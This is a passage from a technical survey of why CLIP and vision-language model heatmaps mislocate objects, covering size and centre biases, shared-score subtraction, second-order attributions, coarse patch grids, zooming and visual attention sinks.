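CLIP's text encoder also favours early words. In the retrieval task with captions naming four objects, the first-named object was the top match 50% of the time with OpenAI's model and 64% with the LAION model. Two sentence encoders trained only on text slightly favoured the last-named object instead. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) also found that putting the empty phrase "This is a photo." before a caption made CLIP-type models worse at matching it to its image, because the informative words came later.

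Abbasi and colleagues propose that the preference for large objects starts in the image encoder, where those objects have more patches, and passes to the text encoder during training because captions tend to name them first. In line with this, the text encoder's preference for the first object grew as one model went from 2 billion to 10 billion training samples. But this doesn't settle which encoder influences the other. If the text encoder relies on the first noun, training would also push the image encoder to represent whatever captions name first, which is usually the large object, so the two preferences could reinforce each other.

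Object size and caption order together have a large effect on accuracy. For example, when a toaster was the largest object in an image, OpenAI's model had to choose between the true caption "a toaster and a car and a hat" and the false "a truck and a car and a hat". It was right in 99.6% of such cases. The experimenters then moved the toaster to the end of the true caption and to the start of a false one, so the choice was between "a car and a hat and a toaster" and "a toaster and a car and a truck". Accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance.

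### What happens at the edge of the picture

An object's position matters independently of its size. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested 17 CLIP-type models on 418 photographs of a household object placed on, under or beside a table or chair. An object on the furniture is usually near the centre, unlike one under or beside it. For each photograph, the model chose among four descriptions, which named the object, the furniture, both (the right answer) or something not in the photograph.

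Every model did worse when the object was off-centre. The drop ranged from 17.5 percentage points for the larger OpenAI model (94.2% to 76.7%) to 56 points for a version of EVA02 (89.5% to 33.5%). Some models scored well below the 25% that guessing would give, so they must have systematically preferred a wrong description. In Chew and colleagues' example, the model preferred "a chair" to "a pot and a chair".

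These photographs differ in more than position, so the experimenters also built a synthetic test called GRID. They placed one small picture, such as a dish or a piece of clothing, on a textured background divided into a 7 by 7 grid, either in the central cell or in the outer ring. When the object was shrunk to the size of one patch, average accuracy over four models was 25.5% in the centre and 22.1% at the edge, a drop of about 3.5 points, compared with 17.5 or more in the photographs.

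Part of the difference may be that accuracy was low throughout GRID, which left less room for a drop. The backgrounds also differ. In the photographs, an off-centre pot appears with a chair in the middle, while the object in GRID appears against only a texture. Being at the edge may lower accuracy mainly when something else occupies the centre. If so, the desk photograph puts the key at a disadvantage, since the mug is both larger and more central.

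Chew and colleagues also looked at which concepts the embedding contained. They used a method called SpLiCE, which approximates an image vector $x$ by a weighted sum of the text vectors of many words (the columns of a matrix $C$), using as few words as it can:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-x\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

For a photograph of a toy dog on a table, "table" had a weight of 0.12 and "dog" 0.03. When the dog was at the edge of the picture, "table" rose to 0.15 and "dog" dropped out of the top eight words. Drawing a red circle around the dog brought "dog" back, with a weight of 0.005. These are selected examples, and the method drops weak concepts by design, so a missing word's concept may be faint rather than absent.

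In the final layer, the class token's attention concentrated on the central furniture, while other tokens still attended to the objects at the edge. Chew and colleagues concluded that information about the edge objects is lost when the class token gathers it. To counter this, they set the class token's attention to itself to zero in that layer and scaled up its attention to the patches to compensate. Accuracy on off-centre objects in the photographs rose by an average of 8.9 points across four models.

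The change multiplies every patch's attention by the same factor, so although they call it redistribution, the centre keeps the same advantage over the edge within each attention head. It alters only the balance between the final layer's patches and the content that the class token already held. The gain therefore suggests that much of the centre bias had built up in earlier layers. On GRID, the change made almost no difference to the gap.

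Finer patches may help a little. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found less positional bias in CLIP's image encoder with smaller patches or higher resolution, but higher resolution did not consistently narrow the gap in Chew and colleagues' photographs. The favoured position also depends on the model. The 2025 study found that SigLIP's image encoder favours patches near the beginning of the sequence, which differs from the pattern it found in CLIP.

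### The person beside the plane

Large objects do not dominate every CLIP map. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the picture, CLIP's map for "person" avoided the vehicle but also missed the person, and highlighted seemingly random places instead. The map for "motorcycle" covered both the motorcycle and its rider.

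Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that CLIP encodes the person as part of the main object's context. This is a plausible reading of a handful of chosen pictures, but the map could also highlight random places because the mapping method failed.

Chen and colleagues have broader evidence that CLIP neglects secondary objects. On COCO, where an image has 2.9 labels on average, the model responded to only about one object per image. Their scoring makes the category names compete for a fixed total, which probably explains part of this. But the neglected objects were often recognisable in a closer view. When they took 20 random crops of each photograph and kept the best score for each category (less a small margin), the quality of the resulting labels, measured by mean average precision, rose from 64.9 to 70.6 out of 100.

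### The part of a patch's score that every prompt shares

None of this yet explains why a map for "key" should be hot on the mug. A patch-text similarity map gives patch $i$ a score $s_i(t)$ for the text $t$, known as the prompt. This score can be split into two parts:

$$s_i(t)=b_i+d_i(t),\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_i(t_m)$$

The first part, $b_i$, is the patch's average score over many prompts, so it doesn't depend on the text. The second, $d_i(t)$, is specific to the prompt. If all the vectors have length 1, $b_i$ is the dot product of the patch's vector with the average text vector. Text vectors share a common component, so a patch that resembles the average text will score well for prompts as different as "key", "mug" and "Tuesday".

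The following scores for two patches are invented.

| Patch | Score for "key" | Average over many prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Key | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the raw map for "key", the mug scores higher than the key. After subtraction, the key scores higher, because the mug patch had a high score for nearly any text. Software often exaggerates differences in the raw map by rescaling the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, which can make a difference of 0.02 appear as the difference between yellow and red.

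Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that the shared part is large in real maps. They compared CLIP's maps for objects in a picture with its map for an empty text string. The maps were very similar, including hot spots in places unrelated to the named object.

But the shared part does not always favour the salient object. Li and colleagues measured contrast, the average score on the named object minus the average score elsewhere, for five versions of CLIP on four data sets. It was negative in all twenty cases, between −10 and −28 on a scale from −100 to 100, so the raw maps scored the background higher on average. For one of these versions, a baseline with contrast scores of the same size but opposite sign raised the overlap with the object from 18% to 41% on the VOC 2012 photographs. A raw similarity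 map for "key" may therefore be high on either the mug or the wall.

Some of the shared part may depend only on position. *ReCLIP++* (2024), a method for dividing images into labelled regions, learns one correction for CLIP's bias toward certain classes and another for its bias toward certain positions in the image. It computes the position correction from the vectors that encode each patch's position, without using class information.

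In maps made through the class token, the part shared across prompts is the attention weight $\alpha_i$, which multiplies the patch's contribution instead of adding to it. Subtracting an average would therefore not fully remove it. Removing it is also not always desirable, because a patch with high attention contributes more to the match score.

### How CLIP Surgery removes the shared part

CLIP Surgery, the method that Li and colleagues propose, subtracts the shared part directly. For a set of $M$ prompts, its score is in effect

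$$S_i(t)=s_i(t)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,s_i(t_m)$$

The weights $w_m$ average 1 and are larger for prompts that match the image as a whole. If CLIP scores "mug" highly for the desk photograph, "mug" gets a larger weight in the average, and the method subtracts more heat from the mug in the map for "key". With only one prompt, there is nothing to average over, so CLIP Surgery subtracts the map for the empty string.

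The method subtracts the same amount from every prompt's score at a given patch, so it changes how patches compare with each other but not which prompt scores highest at each one. The result also depends on the other prompts. If many of them named padlocks and keyrings, the key patch would have a high average, and subtracting it would remove some of the evidence that the map is supposed to show.

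CLIP Surgery also changes the network, and this apparently matters more than the subtraction. Ordinary attention compares two different projections of the tokens to decide which tokens exchange content. Li and colleagues found that in CLIP this often links an object's patches to the background. They compared the content vectors instead, so that each patch draws on patches that resemble it, and let the result bypass some of the network's other layers. On the PASCAL Context photographs, changing the network in these ways raised the contrast between object and background from −16.7 to 31.2, and adding the subtraction raised it to 34.3. They did not report results for the subtraction alone, so it might have a larger effect without the other changes.

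The change to the network improves localisation by a wide margin, but the map then reflects a modified computation, while the match score still comes from the original one.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, found a way to get better maps without altering the computation. They took the term that each patch writes into the class token in the last layer, $\sum_h \alpha_i^hW^hx_i$, and compared that with the text instead of the patch's own final vector. On COCO, the highest-scoring patch fell inside the named object's box in 65.7% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the final patch vectors. Most of the loss in the final vectors occurred where the network adds the attention output back to the patch's earlier content. So CLIP does gather content from the named object, and a raw similarity map hides this by reading the wrong vectors. (These terms cover only one layer, and the results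 say little about objects as small as the key.)

### Evidence that the right patches match the right words

The best evidence that large and central objects don't simply dominate the embedding comes from *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024). Most attribution maps explain the score for a whole caption. Second-order attributions instead score each pair of an image patch and a word, so they can show which patches interacted with "key" in "a key beside a mug".

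The method extends integrated gradients to two inputs. Let $f(a,b)$ be the match score for image $a$ and caption $b$, with a black image $r_a$ and a caption of blank padding $r_b$ as baselines. Then

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^{a}_{ki}J^{b}_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

$J^a_{ki}$ is the average slope of the image vector's component $k$ with respect to image feature $i$ along the path from the baseline, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the text. Subtracting $f(a,r_b)$ removes the score the image would get with a blank caption, much as CLIP Surgery does with the empty string. The factor $(a-r_a)$ would bring in pixel brightness if the method were applied to pixels, but Moeller and colleagues applied it to features near the end of the network.

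The test used COCO photographs containing at least two different objects that the caption also named. The attribution between a word and its own object's box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between the word and the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, meaning that the other object counted against the match.

Moeller and colleagues also compared methods on OpenAI's model. With second-order attributions, the highest-scoring patch lay inside the correct box in 79% of cases, compared with 21% for a similarity map made from the final patch vectors. They also deleted patches in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the falling match score, where lower is better. The area was 16.3 for second-order attributions, 20.5 for random order and 24.0 for the similarity map. Second-order attributions therefore found patches that mattered to the model,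 while the similarity map was a worse guide than random order.

This is compatible with the ComCO results. In the toy vector (49, 4), the mug makes up nearly all of the embedding, but the match with "key" comes entirely from the key's four patches. The mug's size lowers the score for "key" but doesn't change which patches produce it. The heat would move to the mug only if the method left in the shared part or the model had learned to associate the word with the wrong object.

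The second of these does happen. The other object's attribution was not negative in about a third of cases. Moeller and colleagues sorted about 200 of the worst failures from each of three models and found that roughly half came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields. In one LAION-trained model, baseball bats were among the objects with the least attribution in the right place. Yet Chen and colleagues, using a different version of CLIP, ranked "baseball bat" as the fourth easiest of 80 categories to recognise. CLIP probably recognises the bat largely from the player and the field. If so, a map that highlights them is correct.

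The sample also favors the model somewhat, because it contains only objects that are larger than one patch and that a person mentioned in a caption. This excludes much of what people overlook. A positive sign also does not show that most of the positive attribution is in the right box. The median share inside the box was 72% for OpenAI's model but only 49% for the LAION version, so the same method applied to the same photographs can produce a much more scattered map for one CLIP model than for another.

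## Small objects on a coarse grid of patches

Moeller and colleagues tested only objects larger than one patch. A smaller object shares a token with its surroundings, so even a flawless heatmap can only highlight a whole patch that mostly shows something else.

### From 20 pixels to a quarter of a patch

Suppose a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains a square object 20 pixels wide. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks the photograph, and the object's width falls to

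$$20\times\frac{224}{1024}\approx 4.4\ \text{pixels}$$

The object had 400 pixels and now has about 19. Nothing later in the network can restore the lost detail.

The encoder then cuts the image into 16-pixel patches. The object is 0.27 of a patch wide and fills 7.5% of a patch's area if it falls inside a single patch. If it is placed at random, it has a 47% chance of crossing a patch boundary, which splits it between two or four tokens.

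Within a patch, the object mixes with its surroundings. The learned matrix $E$ acts on all of the patch's colour values at once, so the token starts out as a sum of two parts:

$$Ex = E_{\text{obj}}\,x_{\text{obj}} + E_{\text{rest}}\,x_{\text{rest}}$$

About 19 pixels contribute to the first part and 237 to the second. A ViT-B/16 token can in principle preserve every pixel, because it has as many numbers as the patch has colour values. But a heatmap gives the patch a single score, which covers both the object and the piece of desk around it.

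Finally, software enlarges the 14 by 14 map to the size of the photograph. Each patch then covers 73 by 73 original pixels, about 13 times the object's area. Smooth interpolation hides the blocks, but it spreads a single hot patch across about 146 pixels and puts the peak at the patch's centre. If the object can be anywhere in the patch, the peak lands on it about 7.5% of the time. Otherwise, a viewer sees the heat beside the object even though the map highlights the right patch.

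One early remedy is to overlap the patches. In *Adapting CLIP For Phrase Localization Without Further Training*, Li, Shakhnarovich and Yeh (2022) halved the step between patches without retraining the model. On one set of Visual Genome photographs, the share of phrases given an acceptable box rose from 13.5% to 18.2% with 16-pixel patches, but only from 12.8% to 13.4% with 32-pixel patches. Small objects remained a typical failure. In one case the heatmap highlighted a flag, but the box drawn from it was too large.

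### Five methods on 5,047 small targets

*PCLM* measures the problem most directly, by comparing heatmap methods on a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16. Each query pairs a photograph with a category, such as "bottle", and the target is every instance of that category in the photograph. In 5,047 queries, the target covers less than 5% of the image. Five percent of the image is almost ten patches, so "small" here includes objects far larger than the 20-pixel object.

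The score is pixel average precision (AP). It ranks the pixels from hottest to coldest and lowers a threshold through the ranking. At each step $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of marked pixels that belong to the target, and recall $R_k$ is the share of the target's pixels marked so far:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

A perfect ranking scores 100%. Pixels with equal scores count as one step, so a flat map has one step, with full recall and a precision equal to the target's share of the image. Its score is therefore that share, and a random ranking scores about the same. This chance level is 4/196, or 2%, for the key on the desk and below about 5% for the targets in this test.

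Beating chance is weak evidence that a map locates the key, because a map that mainly highlights the mug can do it too. Suppose a map gives each mug patch a score of 6, each key patch 2 and the background 0.5. All 49 mug patches rank above the 4 key patches, so the map's AP for "key" is 4/53, or 7.5%, which is more than three times chance.

The comparison also includes LeGrad, which adds up positive attention gradients from several layers, and CCI, which masks groups of similar patches inside the network and records how far the match score falls. The table gives AP in percent for the small targets. "Nine windows" means that the method ran on nine enlarged parts of the image instead of the whole image.

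| Method | View | VOC | COCO | ADE20K | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCI | Whole image | 11.6 | 5.6 | 3.7 | 47.7 |
| Grad-CAM | Whole image | 23.8 | 18.9 | 19.1 | 13.5 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Whole image | 35.9 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 73.1 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Nine windows | 45.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 | 86.3 |
| CLIP Surgery | Whole image | 37.1 | 26.0 | 22.4 | 63.2 |
| CLIP Surgery | Nine windows | 50.8 | 36.1 | 30.6 | 81.7 |
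| LeGrad | Whole image | 43.0 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 81.8 |
| LeGrad | Nine windows | 34.2 | 19.6 | 17.8 | 84.4 |
| PCLM | Nine windows | 64.0 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 97.0 |

VOC, COCO and ADE20K contain ordinary scenes. The Pets column rests on only 76 queries and deserves less weight.

On the scenes, most whole-image methods perform well above chance but still poorly. CCI is close to chance on COCO and ADE20K, probably because it sorted the patches into only seven groups. Each group holds 28 patches on average, so a small object usually shares its score with a lot of background.

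### What nine enlarged windows recover

To make the windows, the experimenters cut nine overlapping squares, each 112 pixels wide, from the 224-pixel image. They enlarged each square to 224 pixels, ran CLIP on each one, and averaged the resulting maps where the squares overlap. Each patch then spans 8 pixels of the shrunken image instead of 16, so a target gets about four times as many patches. The 20-pixel object covers 30% of a patch instead of 7.5%.

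Doubling the sampling along each side raised Grad-ECLIP by 6.7 points on COCO and CLIP Surgery by 10.1, closing 9% and 14% of the gap to a perfect score. On VOC, it closed 16% and 22% of the gap. Coarse sampling is therefore one cause of bad maps, but most of the failure remains after doubling.

These percentages don't fully isolate the effect of sampling. Stronger magnification might recover more, and the windows came from the shrunken image, so they could not restore detail lost in the first resize. But a window also removes some of the surroundings, and averaging up to four maps per pixel may help by itself.

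LeGrad got worse on all three scene collections, likely because of how it scales its maps. A very small target usually lies in at most four of the nine windows, but the maps of the other windows still have a peak somewhere. If a method stretches every window's map to the same range, a false peak in an empty window counts as much as the target. Stretching PCLM's own scores in this way lowered its AP on COCO from 41.7 to 27.1. LeGrad applies its own normalisation, which may have had a similar effect.

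PCLM, the paper's proposed method, does best, but it receives five example images per category, with the object outlined, rather than just a category name. From these images it computes an average vector for the object and another for the background, then scores each patch by its similarity to the object vector minus its similarity to the background vector. Without the subtraction, its AP on COCO drops from 41.7 to 19.5, below Grad-ECLIP on the whole image. CLIP Surgery uses a similar subtraction, removing the part of a patch's score that every prompt shares.

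A control experiment also reduces the apparent benefit of the windows. PCLM's AP on COCO was 27.7 on whole images, and the windows seemed to add 14.0 points. But both versions blur their maps over 3 by 3 patches, which are 48 pixels wide on the whole image and only 24 in a window. When both used the same 25-pixel blur, the gain fell to 4.6 points on COCO, 7.1 on VOC and 4.2 on ADE20K. About two thirds of the original gain on COCO came from the wider blur on the whole-image map. With the narrower blur, whole-image PCLM reached 38.9 on COCO, ahead of CLIP Surgery with nine windows. On this evidence, the rule for scoring a patch matters more than a twofold magnification, though the smallest targets may need greater magnification.

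Magnification also enlarges neighbouring objects, and can shift the heat to a more conspicuous one. It improved the map for 88% of the small COCO queries and 93% of the small VOC queries, but in one VOC photograph the heat moved from a narrow chair at the edge to a person's head and clothing, and AP fell from 59 to 1.5.

The sharper map, like CLIP Surgery's altered network, doesn't describe the computation behind the original match score. The model computed that score in one pass over the coarse grid, and the object may have contributed almost nothing to it.

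### Enlarging the whole image instead

An alternative is to give CLIP a larger image. *PCLM* tests this with its own scoring method and the 3 by 3 blur, starting from either the shrunken 224-pixel image or the original photograph.

| Input to CLIP | VOC | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at 224 pixels | 44.3 | 27.7 | 24.3 |
| Whole image at 448 pixels, from the shrunken copy | 59.9 | 37.6 | 33.8 |
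| Whole image at 640 pixels, from the shrunken copy | 58.3 | 36.8 | 32.4 |
| Whole image at 640 pixels, from the original | 62.3 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| Nine windows, from the shrunken copy | 64.0 | 41.7 | 36.9 |

The 640-pixel image and the nine windows take about the same time, 28 milliseconds. When both are made from the same shrunken copy, the windows score 4.5 to 5.7 points higher. Making the 640-pixel image from the original photograph instead raises its score by 3 to 4 points, which gives an idea of how much the first resize lowers it, and reduces the windows' lead to between 0.9 and 1.7 points. The comparison doesn't include windows cut from the original photograph, which would probably score higher still.

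The 640-pixel copy does slightly worse than the 448-pixel copy even though it has about twice as many patches. *QLIP* (Chickering, Li and Chen, 2025) describes two properties of CLIP that might explain this. First, CLIP is biased toward objects at the scale common in its training images. The paper illustrates this with an elephant that fits into a single patch, where it can't be distinguished from a horse, and one so enlarged that each patch shows only hide. Second, CLIP learned a fixed set of position vectors for one grid, and a larger image needs new vectors in between.

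The researchers measured the scale preference by setting the position vectors to zero, encoding the same image at its own size and at CLIP's usual 336 pixels, and taking the cosine similarity of the two class tokens. The similarity fell as the difference in size grew. Changing the scale also changes the number of patches, so the test doesn't fully isolate the preference. Using a patch grid that adapts to the image and a small network that supplies new position vectors raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 13B on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details, from 45.0% to 58.6% without retraining the main model. The 58.6% is the best result from a search over settings on V\* itself, so it is probably optimistic. PCLM avoids the position problem by feeding each window to CLIP at the size CLIP was trained on.

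The PCLM results also have limits. The category is always present in the image, so they don't show which areas the heatmap highlights when the object is missing. The metric, AP, measures localisation rather than faithfulness. PCLM got outlined examples while the text methods got only a category name, so the gap between them isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms. All the text methods ran on one version of CLIP, while PCLM also ran on the larger ViT-L/14, where nine windows raised its small-target AP on ADE20K from 27.9 to 39.9.

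### Models that keep more of the photograph

Many generative VLMs take far larger images than CLIP does. A formula from Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, makes them comparable. An object $m$ pixels wide, in an image scaled by a factor $s$ and cut into tokens $t$ pixels wide, spans

$$S=\frac{ms}{t}$$

tokens per side. For the 20-pixel object in CLIP, this gives 20 × 0.219 / 16 = 0.27. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out how several current services resize images. Putting their rules into the formula gives the width of a 20-pixel object in tokens:

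| Model | 1,024 × 1,024 photograph | 4,000 × 3,000 photograph |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The newer models do much better than CLIP, but the object still fills less than one token in all of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B keep both photographs at full size, but each token covers a patch 32 pixels wide. Doubling $S$ requires four times as many tokens.

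However, a model can find an object that is only a fraction of a token wide. Shi and colleagues asked 12 VLMs to find every copy of a small symbol in a picture. The $S$ at which a model found half of the copies ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28. Gemini 4 reached 90% recall and precision at an $S$ of 0.29, compared with 0.76 for Gemini 3.8 with the same number of tokens. A model like Gemini 4 can report the position of an object less than a third of a token wide, but a heatmap drawn over its tokens would still show a square more than three times the object's width.

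Some models cut the image into tiles. InternVL3 uses tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, represents each with 256 tokens, and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. Two sets of tokens then cover each part of the image at different scales, so a heatmap has to combine them. Tile borders can also cut through objects. In Shi and colleagues' data, a 2 by 2 split without overlap cut through 9% to 19% of the targets.

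Magnification also helps these models answer questions, even when they already receive the image at full size. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending up to nine tiles along with an overview raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 points. On the 304 questions for which Claude had already received the full-size photograph, the tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5.

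Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the causes more carefully. They collected questions that three open VLMs answered incorrectly from the whole image but correctly after a zoom into the correct region. In the hardest condition, the models first saw the image with 17 times fewer pixels than the original, or about four times fewer per side. Enlarging the pixels the model had already received, without adding detail, fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, compared with 1% to 3% for a random region. Repeating the model's existing tokens for the region fixed far fewer. The benefit levelled off only once objects were enlarged 6 to 12 times per side, much more than the twofold enlargement in PCLM.

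So these errors usually happened because too few tokens covered the object. But the experiment counted only errors that zooming in could fix, and the experimenters supplied the right region to zoom in on. We therefore can't use it to estimate what share of all mistakes, or of all bad heatmaps, comes from sampling.

Small objects also produce many wrong answers with well-placed heatmaps. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) tested four older VLMs on questions about text in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 was right 39% of the time when the text filled less than 0.5% of the image and 51% when it filled at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the text raised accuracy on the smallest text to 70%. In most layers, the region with the text got more attention than other regions of the same size, and the difference was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. The models could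 find the text but often couldn't read it. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is, so to see this pattern in the maps, Zhang and colleagues had to divide each patch's attention by the attention it got when the model was asked simply to describe the image.

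## Attention that goes to the same patches whatever the question

In many generative VLMs, a few image patches receive a large share of the attention whatever the question. Most of these patches contribute little to the answer, so a raw attention map can highlight blank wall even when the model has found the key it was asked about.

### From a thousand maps to one

In each layer of the language model, every token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. (The key vector has nothing to do with the key on the desk.) A later token $i$ compares its own query vector $q_i$ with the key vectors and takes in a weighted sum of the values:

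$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$ is called a softmax. An attention map shows the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for the image tokens $j$ but not the values $v_j$.

Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head applies this formula separately, so a single token $i$ yields 1,152 maps. Anyone who wants one picture has to choose a token, a layer and a way of combining the heads.

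Researchers often use the last token in the prompt, because it can draw on the whole question. Others average the attention over all the question's tokens, or over the answer's tokens.

Whether attention changes with the question depends on the layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, compared the 5% of image tokens with the most attention in each layer across different questions about the same image. These sets overlapped heavily in the early and final layers but changed with the question in the middle layers. In one example, middle-layer attention went to the menu board when the question was about the price of an espresso, and to the clock when it was about the time. The final layer is therefore a poor default, although it is the easiest to justify as "closest to the answer". In the video model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found a sharp rise in attention to the video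 at layer 31, but no visual information reached the answer through those late layers.

Each head's attention weights always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero, even when nothing in the input is relevant to that head.

Suppose one patch of wall in the desk photograph has a key vector that scores 5 with almost any query, and the other 195 patches score 0. If we ignore the text tokens, the wall patch gets $e^5/(e^5+195)$, or 43% of the attention. If the question mentions the key in the photograph, the four patches showing it rise to a score of 3. Each then gets 4.8% of the attention, 20 times as much as an ordinary patch, but the wall patch still gets 35%. On a heatmap whose colour scale runs from zero to the maximum, the four patches reach only 14% of the scale and look almost the same as the rest of the desk.

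If the wall patch also has a value vector close to zero, its 35% of the attention adds almost nothing to $o_i$. The head attends to the key, but the attention map makes this hard to see.

### Visual sink tokens

Researchers first described this behaviour in language models, where the token that marks the start of the text, or a full stop, often receives a lot of attention. Such tokens are called attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *See What You Are Told* that image tokens can also be attention sinks.

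They began with maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B for single words such as "banana", "knife" and "cup". Some hot patches showed the named object. Others were unrelated to it and stayed in the same positions for every word, which suggested that the cause lay in the image tokens themselves.

They then looked at the tokens' hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. In the irrelevant patches, two of the vector's 4,096 numbers, at positions 1415 and 2533, were extremely large. The start-of-text token has its extreme values at the same two positions. To turn this into a test, Kang and colleagues divided the larger of the two by the typical size of the vector's numbers:

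$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m} x_m^2}}$$

An image token with $\phi \ge 20$ counts as a visual sink token. At that threshold, one of the vector's 4,096 numbers already accounts for about a tenth of its squared length. The position of that number in the vector depends on the language model, so it has to be looked up for each model. Over 100 test questions, the image tokens with high attention split clearly into a low-$\phi$ group and a high-$\phi$ group.

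To test whether the answers depended on the sinks, the experimenters blocked all attention from text tokens to them on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Accuracy barely changed, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably. (The paper shows both results in a chart but doesn't give the numbers.) The comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the random tokens were redrawn in every layer, whereas the sinks mostly stay the same. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that overwriting a fixed random 8% of LLaVA's image tokens hardly mattered either. A second measurement, which doesn't have this problem, was the length of the vector that a token adds to the text tokens, $\|\alpha_{ij}v_j\|$ after the head's output matrix. It was much smaller for sinks than for other image tokens, despite the sinks' large $\alpha_{ij}$.

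Kang and colleagues then tried redirecting the wasted attention to the rest of the image. Their method picks heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image, and most of that to tokens other than sinks. In those heads, it moves 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, to the remaining image tokens, in proportion to the attention each already receives. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about scenes, and from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE. The newer Qwen2-VL-7B gained only 0.2 points on GQA. When they applied the method to every head, LLaVA could not produce usable answers.

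The method is meant to improve answers, and it doesn't correct the map enough to make it readable. In the desk example, it would cut the wall patch's attention from 35% to 14% and raise each key patch's from 4.8% to 6.4%, so the wall patch would still have the most attention of any patch. Leaving the sinks out and rescaling the remaining patches is a simpler way to get a readable map.

### What happens when the sinks are gone

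In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test on newer models, removing the sinks and measuring both the attention map and the answers. They examined ten models on V\*, whose small targets come with outlines. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the target and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly.

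Across the ten models, the direction of the key vector identified sinks reliably, but large activations did not. In every model with strong sinks, the sinks' key vectors pointed in the direction of the main text sink's key vector. Giving eight random image tokens the text sink's key vector turned them into sinks, which took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image.

To remove a sink, they shifted its key vector along this direction to the median of all the image tokens and left its value vector unchanged.

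| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Hottest patch on target, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 0% | 41% | 73% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% | 0% | 68% | 65% |

In the first four models, the hottest patch was never on the target before the edit but often was afterwards, with little or no change in accuracy. Sinks were evidently the main reason these raw maps missed. The target gained no attention from the edit, because the freed share went back to the text sink. It became the hottest patch only because no other patch outranked it any more. Even after the edit, the hottest patch was off the target in more than half of the images for both Qwen models and in 84% for Pixtral, so there must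 be other causes too.

Gemma-4 needs different treatment because, in most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited number of the tokens just before it, and the text sink is too far back to reach. Some image tokens act as sinks instead, but their values are of ordinary size and the model uses them. Removing these tokens changed the model's output and did not clean the map. Three of the ten models, including InternVL3-8B, had few or no sinks, so a correction that helps one model can be pointless or harmful in another.

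A crop test shows the practical effect of attention that doesn't depend on the question. While a model was reasoning about a question, software cut out the window with the most attention, enlarged it and added it to the model's input. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the window missed the target 78% of the time with the raw attention map and 10% with the cleaned one. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the raw windows and by 3.7 with the cleaned ones. The difference is small given how often the raw window missed, probably because the model could already answer most of these questions without the enlarged window.

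### High-norm tokens in the image encoder

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in image encoders. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), they described isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The spots came from about 2% of the tokens, whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

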